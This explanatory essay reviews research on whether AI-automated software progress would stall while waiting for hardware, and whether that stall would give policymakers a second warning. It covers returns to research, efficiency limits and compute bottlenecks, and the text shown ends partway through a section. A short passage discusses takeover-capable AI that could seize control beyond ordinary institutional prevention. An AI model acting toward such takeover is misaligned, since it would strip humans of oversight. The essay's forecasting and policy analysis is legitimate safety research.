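# When AI software gains run out before hardware catches up: would the stall give a second warning?

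## The scenario: fast software progress, then a wait for hardware

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from better hardware and better software. Hardware here means chips and the power and buildings they need. Software covers everything else that makes a model more capable or cheaper to run: training algorithms, data, code, and the adjustments developers make after the main training run. A company can use a better algorithm almost as soon as someone finds it, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

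Software-driven acceleration, which researchers also call a software intelligence explosion or a software-only singularity, is the hypothesis that AI systems could improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. This acceleration would eventually end. Software might near its efficiency limit, the point beyond which better software gets no more capability from the same chips. Or research might hit a compute bottleneck earlier, because experiments need chips. In either case, progress would stall, slowing sharply until new hardware restored it. The stall matters for policy because it might give people a second warning, a period of some months or years in which AI has become much more powerful but its progress has slowed and cannot speed up again without a great deal of construction.

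### Origins of the idea

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual task would also be better than humans at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument applies to both software and hardware.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff quantified the idea in 1985, using hardware as the example. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the calculation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose AI systems take over the research that keeps doubling computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Ord explains that this could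 not happen in practice because successive doublings have demanded more and more research labour and money, chips have physical limits, and nobody can bring a new generation of chips into production arbitrarily fast.

In recent work, software gains come first because software avoids most of that production delay. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately. Hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. The policy paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

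### Effective compute

Researchers compare gains from software and hardware using effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and over a year its researchers find training methods that reach the same performance with a third of the computation. The chips can now do what 300,000 would have done before, so effective compute has tripled without any new hardware. If the developer also multiplies its physical computing power by 4.5 that year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 4.5 = 13.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives roughly these historical growth rates for the largest training runs.

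An order of magnitude (OOM) is a tenfold increase, so three OOMs are a thousandfold increase. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, use the rule of thumb that 3 OOMs of effective compute have in recent years produced one jump in ability as large as that from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to GPT-4. If software improves threefold a year, it would take a little over six years to supply 3 OOMs by itself. Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate, in which software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, and that would take just under four years. If AI speeds up software progress, the same gain could take far less time. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce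 dramatically more advanced ones within months, without any increase in computing power.

An OOM count is only a rough guide to how capable AI would be. Multiplying hardware by software treats them as independent, which is not quite right. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Software progress on a fixed stock of chips might therefore be slower than the historical record suggests. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might leave a system weak in fields where nobody has a clear way to score its answers.

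### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could help make better AI. The companies in their examples are NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the lithography machines that print the circuits.

| Feedback loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay before a gain feeds back into AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | About three months to train a new leading model; much less for changes after training |
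| Chip technology | Research and design at NVIDIA, TSMC, ASML and similar firms | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print a stock of new chips |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, construction and factory work, using robots | Years to build a new chip factory |

The delay for chip technology is mostly the time it takes to print enough new chips. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks. But NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every twelve months, so Davidson and colleagues infer that factories would need about a year to print as many new chips as already exist. The wait could be shorter if developers devoted a larger share of new chips to their biggest training runs. It would be longer for improvements at ASML, because the new machines must be built and installed before printing begins.

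Ord calls the time it takes to complete a loop once its generation time, and his examples range from seconds to decades. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold (the program that supplies a model with tools and instructions) in seconds. Improving pretraining, the main stage of training, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to make the most advanced chips, would take decades. Each of the loops that take seconds affects only a tiny part of what makes a system good at research, and Ord expects them to quickly stop yielding gains if the underlying model stays the same.

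Software would probably come first for reasons besides speed. The work is entirely virtual, and AI developers own its data and know its workflows. In chip technology, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at firms that do not develop AI. The tasks are also more varied, and checking a result often requires a physical experiment. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly.

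The evidence from 2026 fits that order so far. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work by itself, with only broad human oversight, and by August the figure was 26%. Even so, Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion. Chip design is further behind. According to *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a review of how hardware development has sped up, AI agents can now generate, repair and verify candidate designs, but the public record does not yet establish that this work leads to successful physical chips.

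Once a software feedback loop has started, whether it speeds up or fades depends on its returns, written as r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. This larger workforce delivers the next doubling sooner than the last one if r is above 1, but takes longer if r is below 1, in which case progress fades. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and find that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If that held, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But the estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three fields the plausible range for r includes values below 1.

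Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that progress would accelerate through software alone. The chance rises to about 75% with chip technology added, and to about 90% with chip production as well, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. So the feedback loops that take longest to start are also the most likely to sustain themselves. Progress could therefore plausibly come as a burst from software, a lull, and then a longer acceleration from hardware.

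### Gradual, bumpy and rapid

From these pieces Davidson and colleagues build three scenarios.

In the gradual scenario, software progress never accelerates on its own. Further speed has to come from chip technology and chip production, so progress starts slowly and becomes extremely fast only later. Ord's expectation is closest to this scenario. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving its successors probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he takes the possibility seriously. Even in a gradual scenario, extremely fast growth could be only years away. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy with fully automated software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, and growth in the model becomes explosive within six years.

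In the bumpy scenario, software improves quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and hardware-led growth starts slowly some time afterwards. AI would have made one more jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, starting from a point where it could already do AI research. Some progress would continue during the stall because people would keep making chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an 80,000 Hours introduction for general readers, estimates that the total computing power of AI chips roughly doubles each year. At that rate, another thousandfold gain would take about ten years, not counting any software improvements that the new chips made possible.

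In the rapid scenario, software gains 6 OOMs or more within months. By then AI is good enough at engineering to cut the delays in making chips and building factories, so hardware-led growth starts quickly, before anyone would notice software levelling off. The size of the software gain matters here mainly because it affects how much AI can speed up construction. The scenarios don't specify what would happen at 4 or 5 OOMs. A stall could be long or barely visible, depending on how much AI could help with factories by then.

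The bumpy scenario also needs software progress to stop much earlier than it might. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that software could gain about 13 OOMs before reaching its efficiency limit, which is more than enough for the rapid scenario. A stall after 3 OOMs would require a much lower limit, returns that diminish early, or a shortage of chips for experiments.

They say the gradual and bumpy scenarios have received relatively little strategic study, which still seems true. 80,000 Hours sorts opinion into two camps. One expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by an accelerating industrial expansion in which AI and later robots would drive fast growth in physical production. The other expects everything to speed up together over 5 to 20 years. Neither camp expects a pause partway through. Chan and colleagues, writing a year and a half after the three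 scenarios appeared, discuss only the software-driven route, apart from one sentence about hardware at the end.

According to the paper, significantly superhuman AI arrives in both neglected scenarios only after long delays and industrial expansion. For the bumpy scenario, this assumes that AI which already does AI research could become a thousand times more efficient and still fall short of that level. If it reached that level, the stall would come after the dangerous threshold.

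### Two warning windows

The first warning window is the time before software-driven acceleration begins. Chan and colleagues want governments to use it, because progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking and governments may lose the chance to act once it starts. Outsiders could easily miss this window, because companies use their newest systems internally first and could automate a large part of AI research without anyone else seeing it.

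The second window is the stall. Greenblatt and Mallen give a reason to expect more from it. In an online essay, they ask whether AI could become dangerous without "massive compute automation", their term for AI labour or AI revenue raising chip production more than tenfold above trend. An expansion of that size would be hard to hide and slow, since it requires new factories. It would also make the leading developer depend on others. In their example, OpenAI sells AI labour to ASML to speed up chip production. Everyone can then see that AI is transformative, factory construction limits the pace, and ASML and the Dutch government gain influence over what happens next.

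This is a distinct second chance only in the bumpy scenario. In the gradual scenario, the same visible build-up is part of one long warning, and people have no earlier race to learn from. In the rapid scenario, they get only the first window.

Greenblatt and Mallen also say that a second window would be worthless if software progress produced takeover-capable AI before it stalled, because the slow construction of factories would then protect nobody. They call AI takeover-capable if it could plausibly seize control, alone or with a human group, in a way that human institutions could no longer prevent with ordinary measures.

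How useful a second window would be therefore depends on how far software progresses before it stalls (3 orders of magnitude or many more), what AI can do by then, and how long new chips, power and factories would take with AI helping to build them. It also depends on whether anyone outside the leading developers would recognise the stall while it lasted and be able to act on it.

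## How software progress slows as it nears its efficiency limits

How far software gets before it stalls depends mostly on the returns to software research (r) when AI takes over the work and on how far software is from its efficiency limit at that point. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate both and simulate what happens next. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The model is still useful for thinking about a stall because it includes an explicit rule for how progress slows.

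The simulation starts once AI has fully automated research at an AI company, defined as the point when the company could replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The amount of thinking that goes into research then rises 900-fold. From that point, the stock of chips stays the same, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

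### The law of motion for software

Davidson and Houlden use S for the level of software. S doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips would. Some improvements do let the same chips run more copies. Others make the AI smarter or faster, and these count as the number of extra copies that would have helped as much.

Three equations, which they take from a standard economic model of research, describe how S changes:

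```
Rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)
R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)
L = d × S
```

L is the thinking that goes into research, C is the computing power available for experiments, and R combines the two. The third equation closes the feedback loop, since better software means more research labour. The constants a, b, c and d only set the starting pace. The exponents matter more:

- α is the importance of labour relative to experiments. The median estimate is 0.5.
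- λ reflects the fact that researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The median is 0.6, and the authors know of no good evidence for it.
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The medians for the other inputs imply 0.25.

Because C is constant, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). Extra labour raises the rate through λα, while harder problems lower it through β. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. With the median values, this factor is 2^(−0.05), or about 97%, so progress accelerates much more slowly than with Chan and colleagues' 76%.

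The returns to software research are the ratio of these two forces, r = λα/β, or 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. A toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows why 1 is the threshold. One AI system writes one paper a month, and after two papers efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The pace stays the same if it takes four papers, twice as many as the first doubling.

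If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. To prevent this, Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling and let r fall as software approaches it. Every doubling subtracts the same amount from r, and they choose that amount so that r reaches zero exactly at the limit. Writing p for λα, the whole simulation then comes down to two rules:

```
Next doubling time = this doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))
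Next r = this r − (starting r ÷ number of doublings to the limit)
```

Since r falls in a straight line, acceleration ends when r reaches 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings to the limit, where r₀ is the starting value of r. Acceleration ends one-sixth of the way through those doublings if r starts at 1.2, and about 72% of the way through if it starts at 3.6. If r starts below 1, progress slows from the beginning.

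The straight line is a modelling choice that, according to the paper, could be too aggressive or too conservative. The choice greatly affects how suddenly progress stalls. If r held steady at 1.2 until software was close to the limit, progress would accelerate most of the way and then stop abruptly.

### Inputs and results

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
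| Returns to software research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| How many times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is the jump in pace when AI takes over the research. An earlier survey asked five AI researchers how large it would be, and their answers for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software supplies half of AI progress, a mean of 5 implies that software progress alone would speed up about 10 times. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the equivalent figure was 28. The equations above give 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.8 and having each think 30 times as fast multiplies it by about 5.5.

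Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. A larger initial speed-up shortens the whole run, including the slowdown, but doesn't change how far software can improve.

They then ran the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from these ranges. In 57% of runs, software alone produced at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in 41% it did so within four months. It produced at least ten years of progress within one year in 18% of runs, and within four months in 12%. A "year of AI progress" means a year at the recent rate from software and hardware together. Software has supplied about half of that, so producing three years of AI progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

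These results fall between two other views. The paper cites Erdil and Barnett as sceptics who doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of software progress. The other view is the median forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI development. By a very rough calculation, the paper puts only about 20% of its probability on explosions faster than that forecast.

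### A run with the median values

Showing how the slowdown would unfold in a median run first requires converting the distance to the limit from years into doublings. The paper allows two answers.

The limit is 88 doublings of S away if a year of AI progress equals eight doublings. A footnote uses four a year, which would put the limit 44 doublings away, but it is counting doublings of effective compute. Elsewhere Davidson and Houlden estimate that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of S, because a better-trained model is smarter and also needs less compute to run. That turns four doublings a year into eight. Eight a year also fits their assumptions that software has recently doubled every three months and has supplied half of all progress.

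The published results show that the rate is eight doublings a year, not four. Some runs produced ten years of overall progress. At four doublings a year, even the most distant limit would be 64 doublings away, which is only eight years of overall progress.

The table follows both versions. Pace is relative to software progress before full automation.

| Time since full automation | Limit 88 doublings away: doublings completed | Pace | Limit 44 doublings away: doublings completed | Pace |
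|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8× | 0 | 8× |
| 1 year | 35 | 5× | 26 | 2× |
| 2 years | 47 | 1.5× | 31 | 0.6× |
| 3 years | 51 | 0.7× | 33 | 0.4× |

In the 88-doubling version, the first doubling takes 11 days. The pace peaks at 10.7 times the old rate after 15 doublings, a little under five months in, when a doubling takes about nine days. It halves by month 12, again by month 17 and again by month 24. Software progress returns to its old pace after about 29 months and 49 doublings. The remaining 39 doublings come more and more slowly, with the next four taking roughly 3, 4, 4½ and 5½ months.

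So software progress doesn't stop at any one moment in the median run. The stall could reasonably be dated from month 5, when progress begins to slow, from month 20, when software alone no longer matches the pace that software and hardware used to reach together, or from month 29. In the 44-doubling version, the pace peaks before the end of month 3 and is back to its old level by month 20, but it fades just as smoothly.

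The two versions differ more in how far software gets. Eight doublings are about one OOM of effective compute, so the bumpy scenario's 3 OOMs are about 24 doublings. In the 88-doubling version, software reaches 3 OOMs in a little over seven months and is still improving at more than nine times its old pace. By the time its pace returns to normal, it has gained about 6 OOMs, as in the rapid scenario, but over more than two years. In the 44-doubling version, software has slowed to about three times its old pace at 3 OOMs and gains less than 4 OOMs before returning to normal, which looks much more like the bumpy scenario. The median estimates therefore don't clearly favour a stall at 3 OOMs, and the version that fits the paper's own results suggests a later one.

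If r starts higher, at 3.6, with a limit 88 doublings away and the other inputs at their medians, software comes within three doublings of the limit in about three months. The last three doublings then take about three days, two weeks and five months, respectively. This stall would be fairly easy to date, but it would come only after software had made nearly all the gains possible on those chips, when AI would be most capable and a second warning would probably be least useful.

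In that extreme run, the basic model unrealistically has software doubling about every 20 minutes at its peak, far too fast for anyone to train new AI models. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant in which developers must spend part of each software gain on making training runs shorter. The chance of three years' progress in one year changed by only about a percentage point. The slowdown is also more gradual in this variant, because developers can let training runs get longer again as progress slows.

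The paper acknowledges that holding the stock of chips constant is also unrealistic. In comments on the version posted to the online forum LessWrong, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson estimated that if computing power tripled, the slow final part of the explosion would go two to three times as fast. He didn't expect this to add much to the total gain in the first year, because progress slows fairly quickly once r is below 1. Ordinary growth in chip supply would therefore make the gradual slowdown even harder to see.

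### The evidence for r

The median r of 1.2 is only just above the threshold, so the evidence for it deserves a close look. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, provides most of that evidence. It compares how fast software improved in several fields with how fast research effort grew.

The best data come from computer chess. Developers of the open-source program Stockfish measure how much each accepted change improves its play, and they record every test they run. Epoch AI converted the improvements into equivalent amounts of extra computing time and used the number of tests to measure effort. The resulting r is 0.83 (standard error 0.15), which is slightly below the threshold, though the data don't rule out a value above it.

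The central estimates for the other four fields are all above 1: 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. But none is statistically distinguishable from 1, and each rests on a single average growth rate for software and a count of researchers who published in the field. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess. The feedback loop depends on how much research AI can do on a given stock of chips, but the vision estimate reflects the computing needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate reflects how much data a system needs.

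Eth and Davidson also estimate r from algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems has become 28% more efficient per year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates has grown by around 7% per year. That would make r about 4, an estimate they advise treating with particular caution. After allowing for gains in ability as well as efficiency, they put r for AI software between 1 and 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 to account for the fixed stock of chips.

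Davidson and Houlden make similar adjustments one at a time, starting from the estimate for computer vision.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also produces smarter models | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
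| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware with easy discoveries to make | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Easy improvements run out between now and about 2030 | 1.2 |

The fraction 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in computer vision. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found a doubling time of 16 months. The paper treats the difference as a rough measure of how much researchers gained from being the first to explore each new scale of hardware.

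The final figure is close to the starting figure only because large increases and decreases cancel. The first adjustment, for how much smarter models help research, is set at 2, a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If it were 1.7 and every other step were unchanged, r would be about 1.0, and progress would hardly accelerate before slowing from the start. If it were 2.5, r would be about 1.5, and progress would accelerate for a third of the doublings to the limit before slowing.

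The last adjustment also depends on how much ordinary progress happens before full automation. Davidson and Houlden assume that training efficiency improves by about an OOM every two years. Chan and colleagues' newer estimate is a doubling every 4.5 months, or about an OOM every 15 months. If software keeps improving at that rate until AI takes over the research, more of the easy gains will already be gone, r will start lower, and the limit will be nearer.

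Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI are more doubtful about such estimates. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they estimate r for leading language models from the growth of OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power, and their central estimates are just under 1. When they count published papers instead, the estimate is clearly above 1.

Both methods leave out some of the effort that went into language models. Measuring effort by papers on language processing misses work in other fields, such as the "residual connections" that came from computer vision. Counting staff and chips at one company leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think effort has probably grown more slowly in academia than in companies, in which case the true r could be higher than they measured.

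They also question whether the equations apply. Economists developed them for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. In a software-driven acceleration, research effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equations set no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so they imply that enough researchers would make progress almost instantaneous. Treating a smarter researcher as a larger number of ordinary ones is also a guess, which could raise or lower r.

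The widest disagreement is over how much r falls when the number of chips stops growing. Davidson and Houlden reduce it by a quarter. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one common assumption about how labour and computing power combine, all their estimates should be divided by three, which puts every one below 1. Replacing the one-quarter cut in the table with Ho and Whitfill's would leave a final r of about 0.5. Software progress would then slow from the start, long before software neared its efficiency limit.

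Even that would not mean an immediate stall. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, with each later one taking 35% longer. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this is perhaps comparable to the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems from all sources combined.

### How far away the limit is

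The distance to the limit is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate it in two stages, first up to the efficiency of the human brain and then from there to the limit.

The first stage compares AI training with human learning. If the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations per second, 30 years of learning take about 10^24 calculations. The comparison assumes that developers will train the first AI able to fully automate research with about 10^28. If that AI only matches a human expert, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Allowing for uncertainty about both totals gives a range of 2 to 6 OOMs.

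The second stage estimates how much better than the brain a learning system could be.

| Possible gain over human learning | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Much more data: a person takes in very little for the size of the brain | 10–100,000× |
| A larger share of learning time spent on relevant material | 3–10× |
| Better-quality data and teaching | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3–100× |
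| Combining the advantages of the most able people | 3–10× |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3–30× |
| Direct communication between AI systems instead of language | 3–10× |

Multiplying the low figures together gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high figures gives about 14. The paper cuts the top of the range to 10, because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two stages gives 6 to 16 OOMs. The paper treats each OOM as a year of AI progress, since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill earlier estimated about 13 OOMs, which is in the upper half of this range.

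Some entries have an argument behind them. The largest of these comes from a rule of thumb that language models learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained on far more data could match the brain's ability with 4 to 5 OOMs less computation. Nobody knows whether it does, so the range for this entry is wide.

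Other entries are little more than guesses. In the discussion under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one reader asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson agreed that this entry is "especially ungrounded". He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the gains and had others review their answers. He also accepted that the range for the limit should be much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

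Another reader doubted that 14 OOMs was too high, pointing out that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson reran the simulation with the top of the second stage raised from 10 to 16 OOMs. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years' progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. A more distant limit therefore barely changes the chance of a moderate explosion, but it makes an early stall less likely in runs where r starts high.

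Past efficiency gains are only a weak guide to the limit. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is about 2 OOMs in three years, for models as capable as GPT-2. This figure measures how much less training compute developers need to reproduce an old level of ability, while the limit in the simulation concerns how much more ability they could get from the same amount of training. Davidson and Houlden first took the figure as a reason to doubt very large gains, but Davidson later conceded to readers that the room for improvement in ability could be larger.

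A shortage of training data could also stop software progress well before it reaches any limit calculated from the brain. Much recent progress came from training models on existing human writing, and extra AI researchers can't find another supply as large as the internet. They would have to create practice tasks, simulated environments and worked examples themselves. Davidson called the lack of careful thinking about data one of the biggest weaknesses of the model, and of most thinking about intelligence explosions. He also saw a reason for optimism, because internet text teaches many practical skills poorly and AI systems with plenty of time could write much better lessons.

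## How a shortage of chips could stop software progress earlier

Software progress could also stall well before software nears its efficiency limit, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments. To find out whether a new training method works, they usually have to train a model with it. A developer that replaced a thousand human researchers with a million AI ones would have far more ideas to test, but the same number of chips to test them on.

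People who doubt that software-driven acceleration would last also argue that AI researchers would at first get more out of each experiment by planning it better. Once they could plan no better, the easy discoveries would be gone, and each new one would take more experiments than the last. Progress would then slow even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation can't show this kind of stall. In their equation for research effort, extra thinking can always make up for missing chips, although the amount of thinking needed keeps growing.

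### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists often describe inputs that depend on each other with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson applies it to AI research, giving the two inputs equal weight:

```
Y = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)
```

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is the thinking that goes into research. All three equal 1 today. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0, the function is Cobb-Douglas, the form Davidson and Houlden used, and the pace has no ceiling.

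If ρ is negative, there is a ceiling on how fast software can improve. With K held at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit, and Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.4, software can improve at most about 6 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they become. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace.

As discoveries get harder, the pace then falls below the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden's median for that effect (β = 0.25) implies that the pace halves with every four doublings of software. By this rough estimate, a ceiling of 32 times today's pace takes five halvings to fall back to today's, which is 20 doublings, or about 2.5 OOMs of effective compute. If researchers and experiments running in parallel also partly duplicate each other's work (λ = 0.6), the figure drops to 1.5 OOMs. The table repeats this calculation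 for other values of ρ, and its first two columns of results leave out the duplication.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times as much thinking | Ceiling on the pace | Software gain by the time the pace is back to today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 2× | 0.3–0.5 OOMs |
| −0.4 | 5× | 6× | 0.8–1.3 OOMs |
| −0.2 | 10× | 32× | 1.5–2.5 OOMs |
| −0.15 | 13× | 102× | 2–3.3 OOMs |
| −0.1 | 18× | 1,024× | 3–5 OOMs |
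| 0 | 32× | None | Depends on r and the efficiency limit |

A stall at 3 OOMs, as in the bumpy scenario, would therefore need a ρ between −0.17 and −0.1. Nobody has measured ρ for AI research nearly well enough to say whether it falls in that narrow range.

Researchers at Epoch AI made the best-known argument for an early stall. They acknowledged that no good estimate existed for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Since the elasticity σ equals 1/(1 − ρ), this corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI's researchers argued that complementarity this strong would end any software-driven acceleration within one OOM of efficiency gains. Davidson wasn't sure how they got that figure, but it is close to the 0.8 to 1.3 OOMs in the table.

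Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought's note. If any of them held for AI research, the ceiling would be between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. His main reason is that there are many ways to improve AI, and companies may need only one that works with few chips. The CES function instead treats research like a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A compute bottleneck would have to block every alternative, which might include learning enough from small experiments, designing experiments much better, building better scaffolds around existing models, and having AI systems produce training data for their successors.

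Davidson also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. Unlimited researchers could make every part of the training process more efficient and stop each failing experiment as soon as it went wrong. Estimates from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck, because a washing machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. After talking to AI researchers, Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and doubts one below 30 times. These are judgements about a situation nobody has seen, and he accepts that a sceptic could still insist that the ceiling is low.

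He next argues that the supply of experiments can grow without more chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't provide more of these, because they improve the largest models just as much as the experimental ones.

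Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller runs. He adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This argument is good if the measured progress came from researchers' ideas, but weaker if much of it was a by-product of larger training runs, which would have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments.

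The remaining replies are reasons to distrust the economic estimates altogether:

- Studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold. In a software-driven acceleration it would change by several orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers in one survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.
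- Estimates over longer periods give values of ρ closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones suggests that firms eventually find production methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.

In the extreme, AI systems could replace the experiments entirely by working through the calculations in their own reasoning. Davidson offers this only as a toy example. It wouldn't help in practice, because that reasoning also runs on chips and would use far more computing power than the experiments.

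Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. He doesn't expect a bottleneck to matter much early on. Within his range for ρ, the possible paths stay fairly close together until the amount of thinking has grown by about 5 orders of magnitude. AI would therefore improve a great deal before the stall.

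Other forecasters use similar values. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a forecasting model with a median ρ of −0.15, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's own simpler model uses ρ = 0, partly because the ratio of effective labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold before AI automates nearly all AI research, and the choice of ρ makes little difference over that range. The choice matters much more afterwards, when a stall would come. Yet a recent theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves shortages of computing power for training and experiments to future research.

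### What AI companies' spending suggests

The most direct attempt to measure the bottleneck uses data from AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their data set has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

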